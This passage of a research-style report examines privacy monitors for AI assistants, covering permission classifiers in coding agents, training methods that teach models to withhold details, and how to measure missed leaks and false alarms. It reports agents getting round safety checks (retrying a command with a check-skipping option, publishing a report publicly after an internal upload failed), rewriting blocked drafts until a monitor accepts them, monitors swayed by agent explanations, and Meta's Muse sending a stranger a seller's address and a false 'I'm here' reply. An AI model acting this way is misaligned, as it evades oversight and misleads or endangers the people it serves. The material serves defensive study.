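Later tests were less consistent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that auto mode blocked 89% of the clearly dangerous commands planted in a study with 1,053 paid testers, far more than the testers caught. In Yang and colleagues' tasks, however, Claude Code's checker approved 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions and blocked 37% of permitted ones. Those tasks were deliberately ambiguous, whereas real coding sessions mostly involve routine commands, and a monitor's error rate depends a lot on how many hard cases it gets.

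#### Why coding differs from personal messages

Anthropic's 17% and 0.4% don't predict how well a privacy monitor would perform. Coding has a fairly clear boundary, since the classifier treats the current project as trusted by default and most things outside it as suspect. A personal assistant's job is to send information across that boundary. The recipient is usually someone the user chose, and the leak may be one clause in a message the user wanted to send.

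The rules are also easier to write for code than for disclosure. "Don't delete other people's files" applies to nearly everyone, but people disagree about whether a landlord should be told that a tenant has lost their job. Many coding mistakes can also be undone because the software keeps earlier versions, but an email can't be taken back once the landlord has read it.

The two fields are starting to overlap. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps, although its published figures cover only Claude Code. Auto mode's classifier now has rules about where secrets and confidential information may go, and it checks whether a code repository is public, private or trusted before the agent sends anything there. This is close to checking the recipient under contextual integrity, but those three categories are much too coarse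 to distinguish between a user's friends, relatives and colleagues.

### When the assistant explains itself

A model trained to give convincing answers can also argue convincingly for a leak. Anthropic removed the agent's explanations because it worried that the classifier would accept a claim such as "this is safe because the user implicitly approved it earlier" without checking it.

In Anthropic's tests, giving the classifier the agent's messages and the tool results made it worse at catching overeager actions. This supports the idea that explanations can persuade a monitor, but doesn't prove it. Anthropic published no figure for the drop, and it added both kinds of material at once, so the extra length may have caused part of the drop. Withholding the user's messages along with the agent's messages and the tool results produced the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked actions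 that the user had plainly requested.

Unlike explanations, tool results contain facts that the monitor may need. If an agent cancels "job 4417", the command doesn't show whose job it is. When Yang and colleagues stated the permitted scope but left out tool results, their common checking procedure missed 60% of the out-of-scope job cancellations. Adding the results cut this to 4%. But knowing that a job belongs to someone else is useful only if there is a rule about other people's jobs. Without a stated scope, adding the results gave no overall improvement, and the miss rate across all kinds of action went from 58% to 62%.

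For email, this supports giving the monitor the applicable rules and the messages that the draft's facts came from, but not the assistant's argument.

A monitor can also wrongly approve an action without being persuaded by the assistant. The Codex checker rates how well the user authorised an action and, separately, how risky the action is. When the scope was stated, Yang and colleagues found 30 out-of-scope actions that the checker had rated as poorly authorised and of medium risk. It approved 16 of them anyway, and in 15 of those cases it mentioned that the effect was small, limited or reversible. A privacy monitor could similarly recognise that a friend's diagnosis isn't the user's to share, but approve the disclosure on the grounds that one email to one person will do little harm. The gate should therefore stop a message when permission is clearly lacking, however minor the leak seems.

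### When the assistant rewrites a blocked draft

An assistant trained to be helpful will usually revise its message and try again after a refusal. If the monitor makes random mistakes, each new version is another chance for a leak to get through.

Suppose each rewrite still contains the leak and has an independent 10% chance of passing the check. The chance that three tries all fail is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, so the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.729, or about 27%. For n tries, each with a chance p of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With 20 tries at 10% each, it is about 88%.

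Real rewrites wouldn't be independent. If a monitor always misses one kind of leak and always catches the rest, the chance stays at 10% however many times the assistant tries. If the assistant uses each refusal to find wording that the monitor accepts, the chance could be well above 27%. This could happen even if the assistant isn't trying to deceive anyone. It might replace "chemotherapy" with "treatment on Tuesdays" because that seems to meet the objection, and the employer could still guess.

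Nobody seems to have measured how often a rewritten leak gets past a privacy monitor. There are several related findings:

- Monitors can change their verdict on an identical action. When Yang and colleagues put the same 24 out-of-scope actions through Claude Code's checker three times, it approved 13, then 10, then 16.
- Assistants vary too. In the CIMemories results that Schneier quotes, GPT-5 leaked different details when the researchers repeated the same prompt. If every detail had been equally likely to leak on every run, the formula would turn the 9.6% violation rate for one run into about 40% over five. The actual figure was 25.1%, so repetition added less than full independence would predict.
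- Agents do sometimes look for a way round an obstacle. In one of Anthropic's internal incidents, a command failed a safety check and the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check. In another, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public website.

Rewriting also lets a monitor block something without ruining the task, so banning it would be a mistake. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two coding tasks in which the reason for a block led the agent to a safe solution. In one, the requested tool would have overwritten source code, so the agent copied the files itself. Claude Code's classifier also sends the agent its reason for a block, with an instruction to find a safer path and not to work around the block. Anthropic reports that Claude usually finds a safer way or asks the user for approval. After three blocks in a row,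 or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops and asks the user.

A limit on attempts is sensible, but three tries are already enough to reach 27% in the example above. A privacy gate could do better by storing what the monitor rejects. If the monitor rejects "Sam is having surgery" for Priya, the gate can store the fact and the recipient, and the monitor can check every later draft for the same fact in other words. The assistant could still change anything else in the draft. No study has tested this design, and its weak point would be that the monitor may miss a paraphrase.

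### Training the assistant to withhold

If training helped cause the problem, better training might reduce it. Three research groups have tried to train models to share only what a task needs.

#### Rewarding the right details

*Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (Lan et al., 2025) used only about 700 synthetic examples. The dissertation *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) includes the full study. For each example, GPT-4 wrote a task, such as booking an appointment, and a mix of personal details, each marked as required or restricted. The model in training didn't see those marks.

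The model had to reason about each detail and then write its message. A program searched the message for keywords from both lists and calculated a reward:

R = (required keywords present ÷ all required keywords) − (restricted keywords present ÷ all restricted keywords)

Suppose a booking has four required keywords and three restricted ones. A message with all four required keywords and one restricted keyword scores 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. A message with three required keywords and no restricted ones scores 0.75. Sharing everything and sharing nothing both score 0. The model wrote several answers to each task, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely. An answer in the wrong format scored −1.

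On 73 test examples, training raised the share of messages that Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, got completely right from 29.7% to 48.4%. The training also helped on PrivacyLens, which has longer histories and tool calls. According to Microsoft, the leak rate of the larger Qwen 2.5 14B fell from 52.9% to 33.9%, while its helpfulness score barely changed, from 2.37 to 2.30 out of 3. Llama 3.1 8B didn't improve, with 18.2% before and 18.5% after.

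The keyword reward is easy to inspect but crude. It doesn't penalize a message that reveals a diagnosis in different words, or one that reveals a restricted fact GPT-4 left off its list.

#### Two teachers from one model

SELFCI, the method in *It Takes Two* (2026), starts from the idea that instruction-following models are strongly inclined to satisfy a request with whatever information they have. A single reward mixes up two different lessons, using what is needed and ignoring the rest, so SELFCI teaches them separately:

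1. The model receives Lan et al.'s examples with the correct decisions, and writes a reason why each detail should or shouldn't be shared.
2. The method makes two "teachers" from copies of the same model. One has the reasons for sharing in its prompt, and the other has the reasons for withholding.
3. The model being trained, called the student, writes a message without seeing any of those reasons.
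4. At each word, training moves the student's probabilities closer to those of both teachers.

When the two teachers have equal weight, the student's target for each possible next word is proportional to √(p₁ × p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the teachers give it. A word therefore gets a high target only if neither teacher gives it a very low probability. Suppose the student is about to describe an appointment to the user's manager. The sharing teacher gives "oncology" a probability of 0.4 and "medical" 0.3, while the withholding teacher gives them 0.01 and 0.4. The formula gives about 0.06 for "oncology" and 0.35 for "medical", so the target makes "medical" more than five times as likely.

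The study compared SELFCI with a rerun of Lan et al.'s method. Each cell below gives the leak rate on PrivacyLens, then the helpfulness score out of 3.

| Model | Before training | Lan et al.'s method | SELFCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 46.9% / 2.45 | 40.0% / 2.31 | 36.3% / 2.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.0% / 1.53 | 21.3% / 1.27 | 21.1% / 1.43 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 25.8% / 1.22 | 28.2% / 1.40 | 26.8% / 2.07 |
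| Qwen3 4B | 56.6% / 2.59 | 53.8% / 2.59 | 47.1% / 2.62 |

SELFCI usually did better, but the trained models still leaked in between a fifth and a half of cases. Its result on CIMemories was much better. After 48 tasks, Qwen3 4B had violated about 26% of the restrictions without the training, 21% when trained with Lan et al.'s method and less than 5% when trained with SELFCI. The study checked only final responses, so it doesn't show whether the model also leaked less through earlier tool calls or through what it saved to memory.

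#### Learning from people's judgements

Both of those methods rely on a model to judge what is private. Tamber and colleagues, at the University of Waterloo and the software company ServiceNow, relied on people instead. They generated 1,350 scenarios in which current models leaked private information, each with two possible messages. Then 599 people marked which messages leaked, which left out something the task needed, and which they preferred, and explained why.

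During training, the model writes four new messages for a scenario. A frozen copy of the original model, given the people's comments on the two earlier messages, then compares the new ones in pairs. A message earns more reward the more clearly it beats the others. To stop the model from learning to say almost nothing, the researchers subtracted points from messages less than half as long as the originals.

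The table shows results on 200 test scenarios when the prompt also asked for privacy. The first two models are large commercial ones, and the others are versions of a small open model.

| Model | Leaked | Left out something needed | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 14.5% | 17.5% | 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22.8% | 16.5% | 64.4% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, before training | 52.9% | 53.2% | 21.6% |
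| The same, with Lan et al.'s method | 29.3% | 66.3% | 22.8% |
| The same, with people's comments | 17.8% | 55.5% | 33.7% |

The trained small model nearly matched GPT-5.5 on leaks, but it left out something important in more than half of its messages, about three times as often as GPT-5.5. Lan et al.'s method had cut leaks largely by making the model withhold more, which the leak rate alone would not show. Tamber and colleagues also tried a reward model trained to predict people's preferences and leak labels without seeing their comments. Using it also cut leaks, but omissions rose to between 59% and 70%, probably because the reward model had learned to score messages mostly on leaks.

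AI judges produced these scores. Giving the judges the people's comments as a guide raised the average agreement between them about leaks from 0.47 to 0.71, but small differences in the table may still come from how the judges scored.

### Whether training makes the monitor unnecessary

Every model leaked in Tamber and colleagues' test, and the lowest leak rate was 14.5%. The test used scenarios that had already made models leak, so the rate in everyday use should be much lower, but an assistant that writes dozens of messages a day can cause trouble even at a low rate.

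Goel and colleagues' results also suggest that later fine-tuning, perhaps to make the assistant warmer or more proactive, could undo much of the benefit of training while the assistant still does well on the usual tests. Training also only makes a leak less likely. If a user has forbidden any mention of their health at work, a trained assistant will probably comply, but a gate can hold back a message that breaks this rule.

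The strongest argument for dropping the monitor is that it makes mistakes too. As an assistant improves, the monitor has fewer leaks to catch but can still block good messages. For a narrow job such as booking restaurants, a well-trained assistant with little access to data may be good enough without a monitor. Dropping the monitor is harder to defend when the assistant can read a whole mailbox.

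The two safeguards should work well together. In the earlier example, the assistant wrote 50 leaking drafts, and a monitor that caught 60% let 20 through. If training cut the leaking drafts to 20, the same monitor would let 8 through. But the leaks that remain after training may be the subtle ones, and if the monitor caught only 40% of those, 12 would get through. The dissertation calls training complementary to outside gates and proposes testing it together with AirGapAgent's data minimiser, but reports no results for the combination.

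The same training data could also improve the monitor. The three small models that Tamber and colleagues used as reward models labelled leaks correctly only 44% to 49% of the time before training, and 77% to 82% of the time after training on people's labels. A model this small would need little compute to check every outgoing message. But its training should also cover omissions, or it could become as strict as the reward models that led assistants to leave out information the task needed.

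## Measuring missed leaks and false alarms

A monitor can miss a leak or block a message that was fine. To measure both errors, a developer runs the assistant and the monitor together on cases with known right answers, then counts the leaks, the times information was withheld unnecessarily, and the completed tasks.

### Setting up a test

Each test case needs a task, a recipient, some personal data, a list of facts the recipient must not receive, and a list of facts the task needs. Each case in *AgentCIScope*, for example, names the people involved, the protected facts, who must not get each one, and the facts the assistant may use. The cases were also checked to make sure the assistant could finish the task with the permitted facts alone, because otherwise an agent could fail the privacy test just by doing its job. People will reasonably disagree about some facts, and a tester should leave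 those off both lists.

The tester then runs every case in three ways:

1. The assistant works alone. This gives the leak rate that the monitor has to reduce.
2. The monitor judges every message, but the gate lets everything through. Comparing the verdicts with the right answers shows which leaks the monitor misses and which good messages it flags.
3. The gate enforces the verdicts, and the assistant can rewrite what the monitor rejects. This shows what finally reaches the recipient.

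Counting leaks in the last run isn't enough, because an assistant can avoid leaks by refusing tasks. One agent in *Capable but Careless* leaked in 18.8% of all scenarios but refused 41.9% of them. Among the scenarios it attempted, it leaked in 32.4%. Claude Opus 4.7 refused only 1.7%, so excluding refusals raised its leak rate only from 13.7% to 14.0%.

Commercial assistants are harder to test because the tester can't see everything they have stored. Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026), in *FORGETMENOT*, tested five products, including ChatGPT and Gemini, with accounts for two fictional people. They invented unusual details about these people, so any detail a product disclosed must have come from the account's memory. The memory that users could view listed about 20% fewer attributes than the products had stored. All five products also disclosed some details after the researchers had deleted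 the memory. A tester should therefore use a new account for each fictional person, or one person's data could turn up in another's results.

### Miss rate, false-alarm rate and precision

After the second run, every message falls into one of four groups.

| | Monitor flags it | Monitor lets it through |
|---|---|---|
| Real leak | Caught leak (C) | Missed leak (M) |
| Acceptable message | False alarm (F) | Correct pass (P) |

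The miss rate is the share of real leaks that get through:

miss rate = M ÷ (M + C)

The false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable messages that the monitor flags:

false-alarm rate = F ÷ (F + P)

Precision is the share of flags that are right:

precision = C ÷ (C + F)

Precision depends on the assistant as well as the monitor. If b is the share of messages that leak, m the miss rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

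precision = b(1 − m) ÷ [b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f]

When b is small, most messages are acceptable, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than caught leaks.

### A week of messages

Suppose an assistant sends 200 messages a week and 1% of them are leaks. The monitor misses 10% of the leaks and wrongly flags 5% of the other messages. These figures are invented, but the error rates would be respectable for a real monitor.

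Suppose an assistant sends 200 messages a week, 2 of which are leaks, and the monitor flags 90% of leaks and 5% of acceptable messages. In an average week, it catches 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 leaks and raises 198 × 0.05 = 9.9 false alarms, so about 15% of its 11.7 flags are right. Over a year, the monitor reduces leaks from 104 to about 10, but the user also sees about 515 false alarms.

The next table keeps the same monitor and changes only how often the assistant leaks.

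| Share of messages that leak | Leaks caught a week | False alarms a week | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.18 | 10.0 | 2% |
| 1% | 1.8 | 9.9 | 15% |
| 10% | 18 | 9.0 | 67% |
| 50% | 90 | 5.0 | 95% |

A developer who trains the assistant to leak less will therefore see the monitor's precision fall, although the monitor hasn't changed.

The bottom row matters because testers often use equal numbers of good and bad examples. Mukhopadhyay, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *PRIVACYBENCH*, gave five models 322 snippets of conversation, half of which revealed a secret, and asked whether each one contained anything confidential. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged all 161 snippets that revealed a secret and 16 of the 161 that didn't, so 91% of its flags were right. If it made errors at the same rates on 200 messages a week, 2 of them leaks, it would raise about 20 false alarms a week, and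 only 9% of its flags would be right.

Kimi K2, a Chinese model, made no mistakes at all on those snippets. But a model with a true false-alarm rate of almost 2% could also get through 161 snippets without an error by luck. At that rate, it would raise nearly four false alarms a week, about twice the number of real leaks. (The question was also easier than a monitor's. A snippet can contain a secret that the recipient already knows or is entitled to hear.)

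### Moving the threshold

Many monitors can score how likely each message is to be a leak, and the gate flags any message that scores above a set threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more leaks but also causes more false alarms. The table shows how three thresholds might sort the same 200 messages. The middle row is the example above, and the rates in the other rows are also invented.

| Setting | Miss rate / false-alarm rate | Leaks missed a year | False alarms a week | Flags that are right |
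|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 30% / 1% | 31 | 2 | 41% |
| Middle | 10% / 5% | 10 | 10 | 15% |
| Strict | 2% / 20% | 2 | 40 | 5% |

The best setting depends on how much worse a leak is than a false alarm. If one missed leak does as much harm as k false alarms, the weekly cost of a setting is

cost = k × missed leaks + false alarms

Suppose one missed leak is as bad as k false alarms. The total harm, measured in false alarms, is then 0.6k + 1.98 at the lenient setting, 0.2k + 9.9 at the middle setting and 0.04k + 39.6 at the strict setting. The lenient setting is best when k is below about 20, the strict setting is best when k is above about 186, and the middle setting is best in between. A leaked holiday plan might do less harm than 20 false alarms, and a leaked HIV diagnosis might do more harm than 186, so it makes sense to set different thresholds for different kinds of information.

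Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Lowering both requires a better monitor or better information, such as the statement of scope that Yang and colleagues gave to coding agents' checkers. To compare two monitors, a tester should set them to the same false-alarm rate and compare their miss rates. Otherwise, the stricter one will usually appear better at catching leaks.

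### What the main tests have found

Most published tests measure how often an assistant leaks, not how well a monitor catches leaks. They still help someone building a monitor because they show which leaks it will face.

#### Recorded and live tasks

When Tamber and colleagues ran the recorded cases in PrivacyLens on newer models, GPT-5.5 leaked in 39.8% of them and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 51.1%. Their helpfulness scores were 2.88 and 2.74 out of 3. GPT-4o leaked in 33.1% when Wang and colleagues tested it earlier, but the difference doesn't show that newer models leak more, because a small model graded the earlier runs and GPT-5.5 graded the later ones. A stronger grader may detect more leaks.

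PrivacyLens-Live, Wang and colleagues' live version, includes the search for information that recorded cases skip. Without PrivacyChecker, OpenAI's o3 leaked in 17.4% of recorded cases and in 26.3% of live cases where the user made the request. The live figure is based on 150 cases and has a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

The researchers say this happens because live searches are messy. In one case, an assistant has to reply to someone from another company who has proposed working together. The user's accounts contain a public presentation on industry trends, which is fine to share, and a confidential strategic plan. In the recorded version, the tool calls are short and successful. In live runs, some searches failed or repeated earlier ones, and the assistant could end up with the confidential plan but not the presentation.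 When the researchers added a simpler tool that returned all the relevant messages at once, the replies protected privacy better.

Taking more steps probably doesn't in itself make agents leak more. In *AgentCIScope*, which also uses working apps, most agents' leak rates differed by less than five percentage points between the shortest and longest runs. Its 936 tasks cover email, calendars, chat, travel booking and other apps. All twelve agents completed at least 93% of the tasks, and their leak rates ranged from 32.5% for Claude Opus 5 running in Claude Code to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

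The software around the model also affected how often it leaked. Claude Opus 5 leaked in 43.6% of tasks when it ran in OpenClaw, another agent program, so a developer who changes the program should repeat the test even if the model stays the same.

Leak rates varied even more by the kind of information. On average, the agents leaked 84.7% of protected personal preferences and 76.5% of booking details, but only 29.4% of social security numbers and 17.1% of credit-card details. A test made up mainly of card numbers would include few of the most common kinds of leak, so testers should report a separate miss rate for each kind of information.

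#### Long memories

An assistant with years of memories can overshare in many more ways than one with a single secret to keep. For *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) created ten fictional users, each with about 147 attributes covering areas such as health, money, housing and relationships, and about 46 tasks, such as negotiating a lease with a landlord. On average, a task requires sharing about 7 of the attributes, while about 84 are inappropriate to share. The researchers didn't count the rest because it was unclear whether sharing them was appropriate.

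They used two measures:

- *Violation* is the share of a user's attributes that the model reveals at least once in a task where it shouldn't.
- *Completeness* is the average share of needed attributes that the model includes.

Over five replies to each task, GPT-5 had a violation score of 25.1% and a completeness score of 56.6%. GPT-4o revealed less of what it shouldn't (14.8%) but also less of what it should (44.0%). The failures included telling a landlord about a suspended nursing licence and telling a bank's loan officer about weight loss.

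Models often chose the right subject but included too much detail. GPT-5 gave a university's financial aid office 81.7% of the financial facts it needed, but also revealed 14.3% of the financial facts it shouldn't have received. A monitor whose rule allows sending financial information to that office would miss all of these extra facts.

When Tamber and colleagues ran CIMemories on newer models, GPT-5.5 had a violation score of 2.6% and a completeness score of 46.3%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had 16.7% and 60.1%. GPT-5.5's violation score is far lower than any of the older models', but it was measured against different labels. The original labels aren't public, so Tamber and colleagues had GPT-5.5 generate new ones, which means its score partly measures how well it agrees with its own labels.

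#### Conversations about a secret

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues built PrivacyBench around conversations of up to ten rounds, since a friend who asks about a secret rarely gives up after one vague answer. They generated 48 fictional users, with nearly 32,000 messages, blog posts, purchases and other documents. Each secret has a list of the people who may know it, such as a few friends the user has told about a surprise party for a partner. A second model talks to the user's assistant, either asking about the secret directly or steering the conversation towards it.

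| Average over five models | Ordinary prompt | Prompt that asks for privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations that revealed a secret to someone who shouldn't know it | 15.8% | 5.1% |
| Conversations that withheld it from someone who could know it | 35.8% | 27.8% |
| Turns on which the search tool fetched a secret the other person shouldn't know | 62.8% | 62.3% |

The assistants withheld secrets from people who were allowed to know them more often than they revealed secrets to people who were not, which a leak rate alone would not show. The privacy prompt reduced both mistakes on average. It did not change the search tool, which kept returning secrets that the assistant then had to avoid mentioning.

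With the ordinary prompt, indirect questions produced nearly as many leaks as direct ones (15.3% against 16.3%). This suggests that an assistant can reveal secrets when someone merely raises a related subject. But the questioner was trying to get the secret in both cases, so the rates are probably higher than in ordinary conversation.

### How small error rates add up

PrivacyBench's 15.8% is a rate per conversation. If every conversation ran for ten turns and each turn carried the same independent risk, the rate per turn would be about 1.7%. The same behaviour can therefore look minor or serious depending on whether a tester counts turns, conversations or users.

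In the weekly example, each message has a 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001 chance of being a leak that the monitor misses. The formula for rewritten drafts, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, then gives an 18% chance of at least one missed leak after one week, 55% after four weeks and more than 99.9% after a year.

Errors tend to cluster, but this calculation assumes they are independent. In *AgentCIScope*, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code leaked in 32.5% of tasks on the first run. If each run were independent and every task carried the same risk, the agent would have leaked at least once in five runs on 86% of tasks. The actual figure was 46.0%, because the agent leaked repeatedly on many of the same tasks.

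Missed leaks can be concentrated among a few users without changing the expected total. An average of ten missed leaks per user a year could mean ten for every user, or a hundred for one user in ten and none for the rest. For example, a monitor that doesn't flag telling colleagues about a divorce would repeatedly miss leaks affecting the same user. Developers should therefore report the share of users with at least one missed leak in a month, as well as the average.

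New tasks add risk faster than repeated ones because each has a different recipient and different facts to withhold. This is why GPT-5's violation score in CIMemories rose with the number of tasks. For a user with 147 attributes, its score of 9.6% after 40 tasks means that 40 messages exposed about 14 facts. With five replies to each task, the score was 25.1%, which means that 200 messages exposed about 37 facts. The assistant in the weekly example sends 200 messages in a week. A monitor would stop some of these leaks, but it couldn't undo the ones it missed.

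Risk also grows with the amount of data the assistant stores. Mireshghallah and colleagues kept the number of needed attributes constant and gradually added attributes that the model should withhold. GPT-5's violations rose steadily, while its completeness stayed the same. A test on a new account with little in memory will therefore underestimate the leaks from an account used for years.

### How far to trust the tests

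None of these tests shows how often an assistant leaks in everyday use, which is needed to calculate precision. *AgentCIScope* kept only tasks on which another agent, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, had already leaked. A model had also reworded the requests to make oversharing more likely, for example by asking for the source's exact wording. The grading rules in CIMemories and PrivacyBench instead lower the measured leak rate, because they count a leak only if the message states the whole detail explicitly.

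To find the rate in everyday use, a developer would have to label real messages from users who agreed to take part. This takes a lot of labelling because leaks are rare. If 1% of messages contain a leak, 10,000 messages include only 100 leaks. A monitor that missed 10 of those could plausibly have a true miss rate from 5.5% to 17.4%.

Small labelling errors also greatly distort the measured miss rate when leaks are rare. Suppose people label those 10,000 messages, find all 100 leaks, and wrongly mark 2% of the 9,900 acceptable messages as leaks. The test now has 298 messages labelled as leaks, of which 198 are acceptable. A perfect monitor would let those 198 through, so its measured miss rate would be 66%. Several people should therefore check every message on which the monitor and the label disagree.

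#### Who decides the right answers

Models generated most of the labels in these tests, and some are plainly wrong. Tamber and colleagues describe a PrivacyLens case in which a user asks an assistant to send a fertility clinic the details it needs for a consultation. Mistral 7B, a small 2024 model, compiled the list of sensitive facts for this case. The list includes the dates the user is free and the questions for the doctor, so an assistant that follows the request counts as leaking. GPT-5.5 made the opposite mistake in the new CIMemories labels, where it marked a past violation involving medication records as something a job applicant needed to tell a possible employer.

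Having people check the labels helps, but people also disagree. In Tamber and colleagues' data, two people judging the same message agreed 78.4% of the time on whether it leaked and 75.8% of the time on whether it left out something needed. The second figure is barely better than chance because they seldom marked anything as missing. They also saw only the two competing messages, not the full record, so they mostly noticed an omission when the other message included the missing fact. Counts of over-withholding are therefore less reliable than counts of leaks.

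*AgentCIScope* has better evidence for its labels. It includes a protected fact only if a model would withhold it when judging from each of three points of view, ranging from very private to relaxed. A human reviewer later agreed with the label for 94.3% of the 157 protected facts in a sample. However, this method removes the contested cases, which are the hardest for a monitor to judge.

#### Models as graders

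Researchers also usually use a model to decide whether each message revealed a listed fact. This works fairly well when the grader has a specific list to check. *AgentCIScope*'s grader agreed with a human on 46 of 50 tasks, and PrivacyBench's graders agreed with a human on 93 of 100 conversations. In PrivacyBench's seven disagreements, the assistant had partly disclosed the information or strongly hinted at it, which the graders sometimes counted as a leak.

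Graders are much less reliable when they have to decide for themselves what is private, as the low agreement between Tamber and colleagues' AI judges showed. They are even worse at spotting omissions. Agreement between pairs of AI judges on omissions averaged 0.25, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and rose to 0.44 when the judges could see people's comments. A tester should avoid using the same model as both monitor and grader, because the grader may miss the same leaks as the monitor, making the measured miss rate too low.

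#### Invented users and changes of wording

All of these tests use invented people. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues argue that this is ethically necessary because publishing real users' secrets so that others could repeat the test would violate their privacy. Invented data has its own biases, though. Tamber and colleagues found that all three models they used to write scenarios kept producing medical ones, so they had to cap each subject at 25% of the set. Without a cap, a test could contain too many diagnoses, which models tend to recognise as private, and too few ordinary details such as travel plans.

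Results also change with the wording of the prompt. The privacy prompt in PrivacyBench cut Llama 4 Maverick's leaks under direct questioning from 18.7% to 0.5%, but raised Kimi K2's from 14.6% to 18.1%. In CIMemories, stricter instructions lowered both GPT-5's violations and its completeness. A result from one prompt is weak evidence about a product whose instructions will change, so testers should try several wordings and report the range.

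#### Testing the monitor on its own

The largest gap is that few tests measure a monitor separately from its assistant. A low leak rate for the whole system could mean the monitor catches nearly everything or the assistant hardly ever leaks. If the assistant leaks in 10% of messages and the monitor misses 10% of those leaks, 1% of messages leak after the check. The result is also 1% if the assistant leaks in 2% of messages and the monitor misses half of those leaks. The second monitor is much worse, and the difference would show as soon as the developer replaced the assistant.

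Tamber and colleagues ran the closest thing to a separate test. They had four models label 60 finished messages as leaking or not, then compared the results with the researchers' own careful labels. On the same agreement scale, the models' average scores ranged from 0.33 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 0.59 for GPT-5.5. The majority view of ordinary human raters scored 0.62. GPT-5.5 matched the researchers' labels about as well as a small group of people did, though 60 messages is too few to be confident. An agreement score also doesn't show whether a model's errors were missed leaks or false alarms.

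A better test would use a fixed set of human-labeled drafts from several assistants, including plenty of acceptable messages. Every monitor would judge the same drafts and see the request and source messages behind each one. The tester would report the miss rate and the false-alarm rate separately. Tamber and colleagues' data would be a good start because it has human labels for 2,700 messages, including both leaks and acceptable replies. The developer would need to run the monitor and assistant together afterwards, because a fixed set of drafts can't show how the assistant rewrites a message after the monitor rejects it.

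## Deciding when to ask the user

A monitor that can't settle a case can leave it to the user. The gate then shows an approval prompt, which asks the user to confirm one action before the assistant carries it out. Users can also give a standing permission, which stops prompts for actions of that kind. Prompts stop working if there are so many that users no longer read them, and standing permissions can allow actions the user never had in mind. In September 2026, a standing permission led to a stranger arriving at a Muse user's home.

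### The Muse address incident

As an experiment, Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, let Muse deal with buyers for a computer keyboard he was selling on Facebook Marketplace. He had given his home address as the pickup location. He also chose "always allow" when he first connected Muse to his Marketplace profile, according to the Associated Press story *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026). Muse could then reply to buyers without asking him each time.

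Muse agreed a price with a buyer, sent Robb's address and arranged a pickup. Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says*, gives the times from a message Muse later sent to Robb. The buyer reached the building at about 9:15 pm and messaged several times. At 9:27, Robb's account sent an automatic reply, "Yep I'm here!", although Robb was out. The buyer left at 9:38 and gave him a negative rating. Muse then apologised to the buyer from Robb's account and offered to try another day. Robb found out late that night and told Muse never to agree to a pickup without checking with him first.

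David Singleton, an executive at Meta Superintelligence Labs, said he had contacted Robb to investigate, and that in similar cases Meta had consistently found that Muse followed direct instructions and correctly asked for permission. Robb replied that Muse hadn't asked him about the sale until the buyer had already arrived. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, pointed out that Robb's screenshots couldn't show whether Muse had exceeded its permissions.

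Robb said he reviewed the activity with Meta and learned that his standing permission covered a reply template containing the address, according to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026). Singleton said Meta's review found "no breach of privacy controls". Robb said Meta intends to make the permission prompt clearer.

Meta did acknowledge a separate mistake, in which Muse had apparently suggested that Robb would accept $100 less than his minimum for another item. Robb later disconnected Muse from most of his apps, though he told the Associated Press that he might turn it back on.

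Robb's and Meta's accounts of the address can both be true. The permission worked as Meta built it, but Robb hadn't understood how much it allowed. He assumed Muse would still check with him before giving out the address or accepting an offer.

### Why a monitor could have approved the message

The five parameters of contextual integrity make the message look ordinary.

| Parameter | Muse's message to the buyer |
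|---|---|
| Sender | Muse, for Robb |
| Recipient | A buyer who has agreed a price |
| Data subject | Robb |
| Information type | Home address |
| Transmission principle | Given so that the buyer can collect the keyboard |

Sellers routinely give buyers their addresses so that buyers can collect their purchases. A further check would have shown that Robb had entered this address for that purpose. The monitor could then have approved the message with high confidence, so a rule to ask the user only when the monitor's confidence is low wouldn't have produced a question.

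Robb did not know about the visit or consent to it at the time. When he chose "always allow", there was no buyer, price or time to agree to. He had approved an information flow without specifying the recipient, which is one of the gaps Nissenbaum warns against. Arntz (2026), in *Meta’s Muse sent a Facebook Marketplace buyer to a seller’s home*, similarly argues that an agent may treat permission to reply as permission to share sensitive information or arrange a meeting, and that a permission covering anyone who messages the user is very different from one covering people the user has approved.

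Meta could fairly answer that the only use for a pickup address is to give it to buyers, and that someone who turns on automatic replies wants the assistant to handle the sale. Some busy sellers probably do want that, but even a seller who is happy to give every buyer the address needs to know when someone is coming.

The reply at 9:27 should have been easier to stop, because a monitor that looked up the source of each fact would have found no evidence that Robb was at home. However, a monitor that checks only for leaks might ignore a false statement, since it discloses nothing true. Developers should have the monitor check every claim about where the user is, because even a true one would tell a stranger whether the home is empty.

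### What a rule against surprise visits would cost

A simple rule could have prevented the visit. The assistant would have to get the user's approval before committing them to meet anyone in person, and it couldn't give out their home address until they had approved the meeting.

To estimate how often the assistant would interrupt the user, suppose a seller lists ten items a month. Eight people ask about each item, and the assistant sends each person five replies. For each item, three people ask for the address and one agrees to buy.

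| Rule | Prompts a month | Would it have prevented the visit? |
|---|---|---|
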